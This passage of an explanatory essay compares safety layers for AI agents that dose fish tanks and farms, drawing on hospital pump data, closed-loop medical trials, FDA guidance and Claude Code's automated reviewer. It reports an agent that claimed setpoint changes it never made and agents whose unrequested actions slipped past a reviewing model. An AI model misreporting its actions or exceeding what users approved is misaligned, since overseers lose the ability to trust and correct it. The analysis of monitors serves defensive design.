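A keeper can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent has been raising a tank's temperature in small steps since midnight, and the keeper wakes, finds the water cold and turns the heater up as well. Each action is sensible alone, but together they may overheat the tank. An alert should therefore list what the agent has already done.

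Warnings that leave the action to the patient can also help. *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance with a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System's Predictive Low Glucose Alert* reports that users spent less time with low blood glucose when they had an alert that predicts lows than when they didn't, and few turned it off. These findings weaken any claim that only automatic action works, at least for patients who are awake, have sugar within reach and will feel ill if they do nothing. The data came from ordinary use, not a randomized trial, so other differences between the users could explain part of the benefit.

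Hybrid closed-loop control also modestly reduces low blood sugar. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, a summary by the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, reports that people using it spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL than the control group.

### Limits that nurses can override

Hospital infusion pumps give drugs through a tube into a vein, and a nurse normally programs the dose. A *smart pump* compares that dose with limits for the drug. If the dose goes beyond a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning, which the nurse can confirm to continue. A *hard limit* forces the nurse to change or cancel the dose. By 2018, 89.5% of US hospitals used smart pumps, according to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*.

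*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts over three years in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati.

| Limit exceeded | Alerts | Nurse went ahead | Nurse changed or cancelled the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 (79%) | 2,093 (21%) |
| Hard maximum | 160 | 0 | 160 (100%) |

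Many of the overrides counted in the 79% may have been correct. Many doses were only 20% to 50% above the soft limit and well below the hard one, and a very sick baby may need an unusual dose. Melton and colleagues did not judge whether each override was right. The 2,093 changes also can't all be counted as prevented injuries.

The hard limit blocked doses as high as 29 times the maximum. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of the 160 blocked attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster. If the 20 were typical, the hard limit stopped about 120 real discrepancies in three years, but because the sample is so small, the true number could be from about 80 to 145.

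Users can bypass even a hard limit. Nurses ran about 13% of infusions in a basic mode that skips the drug limits, often because the pump's list lacked many of the fluids they used. They could also restart a cancelled infusion in basic mode without further alerts. A tank has the same weakness if the keeper can bypass the approval gate by using the pump's own phone app.

The alerts were also spread very unevenly across patients. One baby accounted for 75% of all the alerts in one month, including all 415 for hydromorphone, a strong painkiller. Asking nurses to pay closer attention to the 415th warning would not have worked. If one tank in a fish room produces most of the requests, the keeper should check whether its probe is faulty or its limits are wrong.

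### What limits miss

Researchers tested the two kinds of limit more directly by planting errors on a simulated ward and watching whether nurses corrected them. When a wrong dose exceeded a hard limit, 75% of nurses using a smart pump corrected it, compared with 38% of those using a traditional pump. When a wrong dose exceeded only a soft limit, the type of pump made no difference. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, smart pumps may reduce errors when hospitals use only hard limits or add bar-code scanning.

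Dose limits did not help nurses catch wrong drugs, because a normal dose of the wrong drug is still within the limits. Nurses corrected 60% of these errors whichever pump they used. The mislabelled powder that killed the fish in Texas would also have passed a dose limit. Bar codes helped nurses catch drugs meant for another patient, but a bar code on a mislabelled container would contain the same error as the label.

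Ordinary mistakes may also be too small for a limit to catch. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes an earlier hospital audit that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. The auditors estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. This is consistent with the 160 blocked doses in Cincinnati, which came from about 370,000 infusion starts, because hard limits are good at stopping rare, enormous errors but not common, moderate ones.

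Hospitals can test in advance which errors their pump limits will miss. The neonatal unit in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reviewed its error reports, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The test cases included drug mix-ups and rates two, five and ten times too high. A keeper could run similar tests with the pump's outlet in a bucket. For the reef tank, they would show that the 40 mL rule stops the 188 mL dose but allows a 38 mL dose when the correct dose is 4 mL.

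At a soft limit, nurses reconsider a choice they have just made and have every reason to stand by, whereas keepers at an approval gate judge a choice the agent made. Keepers might therefore object more often than nurses do, but the low catch rate for dangerous commands in coding suggests that they may still not object nearly often enough.

### A stop that delayed treatment

Making an alert harder to dismiss can change people's decisions, but sometimes it blocks treatment a patient needs. A trial in Philadelphia tested this with nearly 2,000 clinicians, using an alert about the risk of combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect.

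HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes two groups of clinicians, one that saw an ordinary, easily dismissed pop-up warning and one that could not continue without calling the pharmacy. Clinicians held off reordering the drug for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts that required a call, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary ones.

The University of Pennsylvania's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the phone-call group had waited too long for a drug they needed. Penn Medicine, the university's own medical organization, said none of them were harmed.

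The trial produced 194 alerts that required a call. At the ordinary group's rate, clinicians would have held back after about 26 of them, but they held back after 111. The harder stop therefore led clinicians to hold back about 85 more times and caused four known delays, a ratio of roughly 21 to one. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the combination was for those 85 patients and how urgent the drugs were for the four, and a count of reorders doesn't measure either. The same ratio would be excellent for a buffer dose that can wait until morning, but with oxygen a single delay could do more harm than all the other stops prevent.

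### Anaesthetists and automatic control

Anaesthesia allows a more direct comparison of human and automatic dose adjustment. During surgery, a monitor can estimate how deeply a patient is asleep from their brain activity. In *open-loop* control, the anaesthetist reads the monitor and decides when to change the dose, while in *closed-loop* control, software adjusts the dose using the same readings.

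In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three hospitals to closed-loop or open-loop control of propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious. Closed-loop control did better on a score that accounts for how far the monitor's reading strayed from target and how much it wavered.

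Other trials had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes a trial of 242 patients in which automatic control kept the reading within ten points of target for considerably longer than manual control did. Among 70 patients having major abdominal surgery, those under closed-loop control spent less time too deeply asleep. The paper also mentions a machine-learning system that learned to give propofol by trial and error and controlled sedation more accurately than the conventional technique. That study used healthy volunteers, though, and surgery brings blood loss and many other disturbances.

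Controlling several drugs at once is a harder test. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a program managed one drug for unconsciousness, one for pain and one to relax the muscles. All three effects were adequate 87% of the time under automatic control and 65% of the time when anaesthetists adjusted the drugs, a difference of about 40 minutes in a three-hour operation.

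Adverse events occurred in 54 of 60 patients with the program and in all 60 without it. Since nearly everybody had at least one, the count must include many minor events and is a poor measure of serious harm. The system's developers ran the trial. They measured success by the kind of readings the program was designed to control, but an anaesthetist may let a reading drift for a good reason, such as a fall in blood pressure.

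The most likely reason the machines do better is that they adjust continuously, while a person checks the monitor only from time to time. If an approval gate made the software wait for a person to approve each adjustment, patients would probably drift from target during the wait, even if every proposed adjustment was correct and was approved.

These trials don't quite test approval, because the anaesthetists in the manual groups chose the doses themselves instead of accepting or rejecting a proposal, as they would at a gate. Some hospital software does calculate an insulin rate for a nurse to accept. To isolate the effect of confirmation, researchers would have to run the same program in both groups, require a nurse's acceptance in only one, and record how often the nurse stopped a bad change and how often a good change came late.

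Even when dosing is automatic, patients under anaesthesia also have trained staff beside them who can take over within seconds. The trials therefore support letting a program make small adjustments while somebody watches. They don't show that a program can safely do the same for a fish tank overnight, when nobody is there.

### Closed-loop drugs for dogs

Researchers have also tested closed-loop drug delivery on animals, usually to develop treatments for people. But *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure* describes a system intended for veterinary clinics. Isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, can lower a dog's blood pressure dangerously, and the drug norepinephrine raises it. A computer measured the blood pressure of six anaesthetized beagles and adjusted the norepinephrine to keep it within a set range.

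The system kept blood pressure under control, and all six dogs recovered without complications. This is good evidence that the idea can work, but only weak evidence of its safety. Even if the true complication rate were 39%, all six dogs would recover without complications about 5% of the time. The dogs were also all the same breed, while clinics treat animals of different species, breeds, ages and weights.

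The team argues for automation partly because private clinics often have no veterinary anaesthetist, and the vet who would otherwise manage the anaesthesia may be operating at the same time. Asking that vet to approve every change would interrupt the surgery to get a non-specialist's opinion. Approval is most useful when the reviewer knows more than the machine about the case at hand. A shrimp farmer who doesn't know water chemistry would be in much the same position as the vet when asked to approve a dosing agent's changes.

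### The FDA on operators and fallback

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises makers of devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. The advice isn't binding and concerns human patients, but much of it applies with little change to systems that control tanks and barns.

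It describes several ways in which automation can make its operator less useful:

- *Complacency* is watching a machine less often or less carefully because it seems reliable.
- *Automation bias* is believing the machine's information without checking it.
- *Loss of situational awareness* is knowing less about the patient because the machine makes the decisions.
- *Skill degradation* is losing the ability to decide and act because the machine always does both.

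Approval fatigue is closely related to complacency, so a gate does not remove these problems.

If a medical device's instructions rely on the user to recognize danger and intervene, the FDA doesn't accept that as a safeguard by itself. The maker should also supply test results showing that users can do it. Under the same standard, a company selling a tank agent with an approval gate would have to show that ordinary keepers catch bad doses, at night and on a phone, before counting the gate as protection. No such test seems to exist yet.

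A device also needs a *fallback mode*, which it enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the pump might continue at a preset fixed rate and display the reason. The equivalent on the reef tank is to keep dosing the usual 30 mL a day when the alkalinity tester fails. If the fallback needs a person, the designer should allow for that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls.

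Before automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they did in the meantime. This would prevent the double dose at the reef tank when somebody has already added buffer by hand. Limits on the total dose should also count whatever the device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. Otherwise, a controller that detects no change will dose again. Insulin programs keep this count by assuming that a dose stays active for several hours.

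*Good control can hide a worsening problem.* Suppose a blood-pressure machine keeps the reading normal by giving more of the drug every hour. The low-pressure alarm never sounds, even though the patient may be bleeding. The FDA advises makers to show how much treatment the device is giving and to warn the user when it nears its limits.

A tank can deteriorate in the same way. An aerator that speeds up a little each day may hold oxygen at 8 mg/L while uneaten food rots in a corner. The oxygen reading stays normal until the aerator reaches full speed, after which it can't make up for any further loss of oxygen. A useful alert would therefore track the aerator's speed as well as the oxygen level. A useful approval request would report both too, since a keeper who sees "oxygen normal" every evening has no reason to look in the corner.

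The guidance also warns against applying a rule more often without retesting it. If a drug's dose was adjusted hourly in a clinical study, a controller that applies the same dosing table every few minutes may behave differently, because earlier changes have not yet taken effect. Many aquarium dosing instructions assume that a person tests the water once a day, so an agent that follows them every half hour is using them at a frequency nobody has tested.

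The FDA suggests that training include practice sessions in which users experience failures, including their own complacency. It gives no specific recommendations for machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency individually. A general-purpose language model controlling a pump is even further from the devices the FDA had in mind when it wrote the guidance.

### From one patient to a tank of fish

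The trials support automatic control by narrow programs, but not necessarily by an agent. An insulin program can give more or less insulin, but it can't switch to a different drug, misread an email or invent a reason to recalibrate its sensor. When Rosenthal's language model had to hold a simulated plant steady, it did about ten times worse than a conventional controller. The medical results therefore better support having a simple program handle routine dosing, with the agent proposing changes to the program's settings, than having the agent run the pump.

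Test results also become outdated faster for an agent than for a pump. FLAIR tested particular versions of two programs, and a doctor can prescribe a pump that behaves like the one in the trial. The company behind a language model may replace it several times a year, and a new version can respond differently to the same readings, so results from the old version may not apply.

Patients also help keep medical machines safe. An insulin user who feels shaky can eat some sugar, whatever the sensor reads. An anaesthetized patient can't speak, but monitors measure the patient's body. A fish tank's probes usually measure only the water, so if the fish are gasping while the readings are normal, the machine can't detect the problem.

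Finally, an insulin pump treats one person, while anything a dosing pump adds to a tank reaches every animal in it. A dose that suits the hardy fish may kill the shrimp. If one fish reacts badly, the keeper cannot stop treatment for that fish alone without a second tank to move it to.

Shared water also limits what a trial can show. In FLAIR, Bergenstal and colleagues studied 113 people, each with a separate pump and sensor, so one faulty sensor could affect only one pump. If an agent looks after 113 fish in one tank for 12 weeks and they all survive, that is evidence from only one tank, because a single bad dose would have threatened every fish. Researchers would need about 113 tanks to match FLAIR.

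## Which checks work without a person?

Fixed limits, simple switches and small containers can stop most large overdoses while the keeper sleeps, and a simple controller can start an aerator without an agent. A second AI model can also review the agent's proposals. These layers have different gaps:

| Layer | On the reef tank | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limit in software | No more than 40 mL in 24 hours | A pump that sticks on |
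| Interlock | A timer cuts the pump's power after 11 minutes | Many short runs |
| Physical limit | The container holds only 105 mL | A refill with stronger solution |
| Watchdog | A simple program takes over if the agent goes silent | An agent that is running but wrong |
| Redundant sensor | A second alkalinity tester | An error that both testers share |
| Second model | A model can block the agent's proposals | A danger the model has no data about |

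### Limits on a dose

*Operating limits* are fixed bounds on amount, rate and total that software or hardware enforces whatever the agent proposes. Some aquarium controllers already adjust doses within such limits, without AI or approval. Neptune Systems' *Trident Controlled Dosing* gives the example of a tank that normally gets 50 mL of calcium solution a day and has a calcium target of 400. If a test reads 440, the controller cuts the dose by 35%, or 17.5 mL. If it reads above 440 or below 360, the controller returns to 50 mL, because the test may be wrong.

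For alkalinity, Neptune Systems' *Trident Controlled DŌS* recommends a range of 0.4 dKH either side of the target and a 35% limit on changes to the dose. With a target of 8.5 dKH and a usual dose of 30 mL, the reef tank could get at most 40.5 mL a day. The false reading of 6.0 is far outside the range, so the dose would stay at 30 mL instead of rising to 188 mL.

The drawback is that when 6.0 is correct, the controller keeps giving the usual dose and alkalinity stays too low until somebody steps in. Neptune Systems tells owners to raise the target in stages. For a tank at 6.0 with an ideal of 9.0, it suggests a first target of 6.7, but a reading of 6.0 would still be outside the recommended range. The owner would have to start at 6.4 or widen the range.

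Another manufacturer, GHL, caps large corrections instead of ignoring them. In its example, the controller calculates an extra 30 mL, but the limit is 20 mL, so it adds 20. Capping a correction works better than ignoring it when the reading is right, but worse when the reading is wrong. If the reef tank's tester stuck at 6.0 and the controller added an extra 20 mL every day, the extra doses would add up to the 188 mL overdose in ten days.

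*PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software design for AI agents that control robots and other devices, may move a value into the permitted range if the command keeps its meaning, but unclear or unsafe commands are rejected "rather than silently repaired". For a dosing pump, rejection is usually better, because an agent that proposes 188 mL when the limit is 40 mL has probably misjudged the tank, and the keeper should know.

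Limits also slow the errors they can't stop. If the tester got stuck reading just above 8.1 dKH, which is inside the range, the controller would add up to 10.5 mL too much each day. Alkalinity would take about 18 days to rise by 2.5 dKH, and a weekly manual test would reveal the problem after a rise of at most 1 dKH.

### Timers, switches and small containers

A software limit can't stop a pump that keeps running after the command ends. The manual for a swimming-pool doser, *Aquacontrol Cl2 Deluxe 2 4 L H*, describes a time limit that guards against a failed electrode. The pump delivers 2.4 litres an hour, so with a 60-minute limit it can add at most 2.4 litres before it switches off and raises an alarm. The reef tank's pump delivers 4 mL a minute, so an 11-minute limit would stop it at 44 mL.

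The timer should be a separate device that cuts the pump's power, because a fault that keeps the pump running may also disable a timer written into the pump's own program. The pump should then stay off until somebody resets the timer. Otherwise, an agent could restart the pump every 12 minutes.

ReefTankDave, a mechanical engineer who posts on a reef-keeping forum, combined several such safeguards. A separate pump that replaces evaporated water has a float valve, three switches and a small reservoir. If the pump runs for more than two minutes, the controller turns it off until the owner logs in.

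The dosing containers hold about a week's supply, or 250 mL. If a pump stuck on, the alkaline solution would raise the tank's alkalinity by about 3 dKH, which ReefTankDave thinks the tank would probably survive. As a backup, the controller cuts power to the dosing pump if pH rises by more than 0.2 in less than a minute. In the owner's tests, this detected any single dose above 20 mL.

The solution flows through the main tank before it reaches the pH probe, so the corals are exposed before this backup can respond. A slow leak might also never raise pH quickly enough to trigger it. ReefTankDave adds that most of the safeguards depend on the same controller, so one fault there could disable several of them.

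A small container limits an overdose without relying on a controller. On the reef tank, a week's supply is 210 mL, enough to raise alkalinity by 2.8 dKH. The keeper should put in no more than 105 mL, so that even if it all empties at once, alkalinity rises by only 1.4 dKH, the largest correction Bulk Reef Supply would make in one day. That amount lasts three and a half days, so the keeper must refill the container twice a week. If the keeper forgets, alkalinity falls by about 0.4 dKH a day, which is much less dangerous than an overdose.

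Some devices that look like interlocks depend on software. The reservoir described in Neptune Systems' *DDR manual* has switches that can stop the dosing pump when the solution runs low, but only through the controller's program. An agent that can edit that program could remove the protection.

Heaters need similar backup. A second thermostat, wired in series with the first and set to 28 °C, cuts the power if the first one sticks on, whatever setpoint the agent chose. The second thermostat can't help if the heater fails in cold weather, so the keeper also needs a second heater and an alarm.

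### When the agent goes silent

A *watchdog* is a program or device that monitors a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and acts when the signal stops. *PhyAgentOS* uses one to limit the effects of a failed component or connection. On a tank, the watchdog could hand control back to a thermostat and a fixed daily dose. It could also restart the agent, as the recovery program in DeVido's tomato experiment presumably did.

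The right fallback depends on the device. The sockets on GHL's power bars switch off by default if they lose contact with the main controller, which can happen when a cable comes loose or during a software update. That is sensible for a dosing pump, but if a socket powers the return pump in a densely stocked tank, a routine update could leave the fish short of oxygen within 20 minutes. Owners can choose a different fallback for each socket. The Greater Iowa Reef Society recommends "on" for a return pump and treats a dosing pump as a separate case.

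A watchdog must also act quickly enough. If the agent sends a heartbeat every five minutes and the watchdog acts after two are missing, it could take ten minutes to respond, which is half the time the dense tank has before oxygen falls to 4 mg/L.

Even a fast watchdog detects only that the agent has stopped. One of the climate-control agents that Joo and Kim tested reported setpoint changes for more than three hours without making any, and it would have sent every heartbeat on time. The emergency aerator should therefore start when oxygen drops below 6 mg/L, whether or not the agent seems to be working.

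### A water model between the agent and the valve

Simple limits treat every 30 mL dose alike, whatever state the water is in. A more capable check predicts what an action will do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, published in October, built an irrigation agent whose language model can only propose an amount of water. Conventional software decides how much reaches the valve:

1. A program uses soil and weather data to estimate how much water the soil holds around the roots.
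2. The language model proposes an amount of irrigation for the day.
3. A soil-water model calculates the result, and the language model can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds.
4. A program simulates several amounts near the final proposal, as well as no irrigation and a full refill. It picks the one that breaks the fewest physical rules over the next 24 hours, and uses cost to break ties.
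5. A final gate cuts the amount if it is more than the soil can hold.

The soil-water model is a simple sum:

water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − water lost to air and plants − drainage

The final gate uses a similar one, where *field capacity* is the most water the soil can hold before it drains:

maximum irrigation = field capacity − water today − expected rain

In one example, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water and has a field capacity of 71.8 mm. If no rain were due, the gate would allow up to 52.1 mm of irrigation. The language model first proposes 8 mm, then 4 mm, then none. Without irrigation, the soil would lose 3.8 mm and end the day at 15.9 mm, above the 10.5 mm at which plants wilt.

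The first revision followed a warning that more water would increase the risk of drainage. But 8 mm would have left the soil at 23.9 mm, and drainage in the model starts only at 71.8 mm. Liu and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, but it shows that a check can prompt a reasonable decision for a poor reason. Looking only 24 hours ahead works for irrigation, since water helps as soon as it arrives, but it would not be enough for a tank whose bacteria need weeks to recover.

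Liu and colleagues tested the agent on past records from potato fields in Michigan and maize fields in Texas and Colorado. Their score adds up irrigation, water shortage, runoff and drainage, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Cost score | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Mímir | 101 | 2.58 mm |
| Refill when half the usable water is gone | 134 | 10.58 mm |
| Replay what the farmers did | 791 | 5.32 mm |
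| Replace the water lost since the last irrigation | 441 | 12.70 mm |
| Program trained by trial and error | 924 | 0.35 mm |

The agent used 51% less water than the farmers and scored 25% better than the half-empty rule. The trained program used the least water but had the worst score, because it left the crops too dry. These scores depend on the weight given to each kind of harm, which the paper does not report. No water flowed in the test, so it can't show the effect of a blocked pipe or a stuck valve.

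Liu and colleagues then removed one part at a time. They ran these tests on different portions of the data, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Part removed | Cost score with it | Cost score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the results | 149.5 | 730.5 |
| Final limits on the action | 147.2 | 259.9 |
| Revision of the proposal | 109.1 | 180.5 |
| Memory of earlier seasons | 103.0 | 157.5 |

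Without the simulation, irrigation fell from 3.29 to 0.45 mm, so the agent was probably under-watering. The language model's size mattered much less. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 96, one with 8 billion scored 104, and two larger ones did about as well. The conventional software evidently accounts for much of the system's performance, and it might work without a language model. Liu and colleagues accept that their results don't show that a language model is necessary.

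The final gate protects only against overwatering. It never forces the agent to irrigate, so crops could still dry out if the forecast were wrong. A gate with the same design could block an overdose of buffer in a fish tank, but it would not start an aerator.

A similar model could block the 2:10 dose, which the pH interlock would let through. With total ammonia set to an assumed 1 mg/L, it would predict the harmful rise in toxic ammonia. But this works only if the builder thought to include ammonia, and the model needs a cautious default for the ammonia level when nobody has tested the water recently.

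Blocking bad actions doesn't guarantee that a good one remains. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) used recorded data from an experimental water-treatment plant and simulated 15 attacks that raised a tank's water-level reading. In eight trials, a forecasting model predicted that the level would pass the danger line of 1,000 mm. A language model then suggested three ways to drain the tank, and the software chose the one with the lowest predicted peak level.

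The system never carried out a physically invalid action, such as adding water to an overfull tank. But in three of the eight trials, the predicted level passed the danger line. In one of them, the best suggestion lowered the peak only from 1,105 to 1,076 mm. If the software had rejected all three suggestions, it would have kept monitoring while the tank filled. A tank that holds animals needs a better last resort, such as a fixed emergency action that doesn't depend on the language model.

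### A reviser and a final guard

The wheat-growing system that Kaushik and colleagues tested in September 2026 uses a second language-model agent, as well as fixed limits, to check decisions. Six fixed programs summarize the crop's condition, and a manager agent combines their reports. A decision agent then chooses an action, such as adding nitrogen, and an amount. A revision agent checks the amount, and a final program without AI checks that the action is valid, permitted and correctly formatted. Afterwards, a reflection agent reviews the result and advises the other agents.

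The revision agent can raise or lower an amount, but it can't cancel the action or switch to another. In one published example, the reflection agent advises it to reject irrigation while the soil is moist enough, but the revision agent can't do that. This restriction would be dangerous in a fish tank, because if the first agent chose the wrong drug, the revision agent could only change the dose.

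In the simulated conditions where a conventional learning program was trained, it grew 5,976 kg of wheat per hectare and the agents grew 4,152. With different weather, location and soil, the agents grew 6,519 kg and the program only 110. The agents also used less than 28% of the program's amount of water and of each fertilizer.

These results show that the agents could adapt, at least in simulation, but not how much the checks helped. Kaushik and colleagues did not run the system without the revision agent or the final guard, and they did not report how often the guard blocked an action.

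The trained program provides better evidence about limits. It chose from the same permitted amounts as the agents, at most 2 cm of water or 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare at a time. Each action was within the limit, but it acted far too often and applied 141 cm of water and 554 kg of nitrogen over one season. The reef tank's 24-hour total guards against the same problem.

Checking the format of a command is weaker still. In the trout-feeding tests that Liang and colleagues report, both trained versions of the model gave correctly formatted answers for all 30 video clips, but the earlier version's answer for one clip was to continue feeding when the rules restricted it. The later version's only error was to classify medium feeding as weak, which would have given the fish less food. A guard could have caught the first error by applying the feeding rules itself.

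### Twenty-five refused commands

In Joo and Kim's tests at a climate-control plant in South Korea, a safety layer enforced fixed limits on real equipment. Over 14 runs, the agents sent it 61 commands, and it refused 25.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in that run | 11 |
| Drying-rotor setpoint, not allowed in that run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in that run | 1 |
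| Total change too large | 9 |
| Single change too large | 1 |

The layer first checks whether the agent may change that setpoint and whether the value is within the permitted range. It then checks whether a person has changed anything recently. Finally, it limits the size of each change, the total change and the time between changes. On a fish tank, the check for recent changes by a person could stop an agent from adding buffer just after the keeper had done so, provided the keeper recorded it.

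Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the agents had to learn this from the refusals. This partly explains the 41% refusal rate. Many of the refused commands were also sensible. The agents tried 11 times to adjust the chilled water together with the air temperature, as the plant's own guidance recommends.

The layer also made the temperature task harder. The agents had to warm a room by about 0.6 °C (anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success). The layer let them change the air setpoint by 3 °C in total, which could warm the room by only about 0.5 °C. One agent kept asking for more, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. That did no harm in a test room, but if newly hatched chicks needed another 2 °C, the same limit would leave them cold, and a person would need to know.

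Fixed checks also work the same way whichever model sends the command, so the 40 mL limit still holds when a company replaces the model behind a tank agent. *APEXA* (2026), an agent system for an X-ray research facility, checks five things before it moves a motor, including position, speed and running time. Its developers tested the checks on simulated equipment with four language models from three companies, and report 0 failures in 200 tests.

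### A second model as the reviewer

Fixed rules can't tell whether an action is what the user wanted. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second language model tries to judge this. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, each action goes through these steps, with some exceptions:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids the action, the software follows it. A rule can also require a person's approval.
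2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without review.
3. The reviewing model checks everything else.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version that checks actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews it with step-by-step reasoning. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

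The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. On the reef tank, it might treat "keep alkalinity at 8.5" as permission for the 188 mL dose.

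The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or, normally, its tool results. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps malicious text on a web page from influencing the reviewer.

The missing results are a serious problem for a tank. The reviewer would receive the instruction to keep alkalinity at 8.5 and the command to run pump 2 for 47 minutes, but not the last three test results, which were normal and are the best evidence that the dose is wrong. Anthropic lets developers pass extra information to the reviewer, so a developer could include the tests, but would have to think of doing so.

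The reviewer will also enforce a user's instruction not to do something. But that instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, as seems to have happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

### When the reviewer keeps blocking

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses automatic mode and goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Automatic mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. The pause protects against an agent that keeps trying to get around a refusal, and gives the user a chance to correct a reviewer that is too strict.

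Asking a person about a blocked action works only if somebody is there. In an unattended run with no way to reach anyone, the action doesn't happen and the agent carries on with its work. If the reviewing model gives no verdict, perhaps because the connection drops, the software normally refuses the action. That is a good default for deleting files, but a lost connection must not keep an aerator off, so a tank's emergency actions should bypass the reviewing model.

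Anthropic's best evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database, and also graded how clearly the user had asked for the action. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with automated review. Automated review had the lower rate at every level of harm that Anthropic tested.

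The percentages reflect users' own choice of mode, and they cover only sessions that the safety system flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and automatic mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't report either flagging rate, but automatic sessions would need to be flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones to reverse the result.

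Together with the study of 1,053 testers, this is reasonable evidence that automated review beats hurried approval for coding. There are several reasons why the same might not be true for animals:

- The reviewer's standard rules cover things like deleted files, leaked passwords and changes to live software. None of them mentions ammonia or oxygen.
- A programmer's request often shows what is dangerous about it, whereas the danger of a dose may depend on a test that nobody has done.
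- A wrongly blocked command usually costs a programmer one more attempt. A wrongly blocked aerator could cost a keeper every fish.
- The keeper may know things that aren't in any message, such as that the shrimp are new or that somebody cleaned the filter yesterday.

A builder could write rules for tanks and give an automated reviewer the latest test results. The reviewer might then do better than a tired keeper, but nobody seems to have measured this.

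### When one probe misleads every layer

Several imperfect checks can be very reliable together if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of wrong doses and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one wrong dose in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 20% of wrong doses result from a bad probe that all three layers rely on. None of the layers catches these, so about 20% of wrong doses get through, 200 times as many as before. A fourth layer that uses the same probe would make almost no difference. A separate test that catches nine out of ten bad readings would cut the share that gets through to about 2%.

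The 2:00 a.m. reading on the reef tank could cause this kind of failure. If the tester's readings drifted from 8.5 to 6.0 over several weeks, the history would look plausible. The agent would calculate a correction, a model of the water would predict a good result, and the second AI would find that the dose matched the keeper's instructions. The keeper would see the same numbers on the phone and approve the dose. Only the limit on the dose amount would help, because it doesn't depend on the reading.

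False readings can also set off the safety equipment. Joo and Kim's plant once went through a series of automatic stops after a humidity reading stuck at 0%. The plant's humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly operates. If a false reading triggered an automatic stop of a barn's fans, the animals could die.

A second probe helps, but if the two disagree, the software can't tell which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading. All three can still be wrong if the keeper calibrated them with the same bad solution or put them in the same still corner of the tank. A different kind of evidence is often better. If the tester shows alkalinity falling quickly but the scale shows that the usual dose left the container, the tester needs checking.

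When two instruments disagree, the software should choose the response that does less harm. If one oxygen probe reads 4 mg/L and the other reads 8, it should start the aerator and call the keeper. If two alkalinity testers disagree, it should make no correction and continue the usual daily dose.

### When a limit blocks a treatment

A limit based on normal days can block the right action on an unusual one. Suppose a tank normally gets 10 mL of dechlorinator with its incoming water, and the limit is 20 mL. One night, the water company adds much more chlorine than usual, and the water needs 40 mL. The agent proposes 40 mL, and the limit blocks it.

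Raising the limit to 40 mL would allow larger mistakes all year. It is safer to close the water inlet automatically when a sensor detects chlorine, which gives the keeper time to decide, as long as the tank can run without new water. The keeper could also fill a separate container with a single emergency dose, which the software would release only if the sensor detected chlorine after the inlet had closed. The container would then be empty, so the software could not release a second dose.

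Another danger is that a keeper whose controller keeps blocking sensible doses may switch its limits off, like the nurses who bypassed their pumps' drug limits. The keeper should review the blocked doses every month or so. If many were reasonable, it is better to change one limit carefully than to keep overriding it.

### What the layers leave to the keeper

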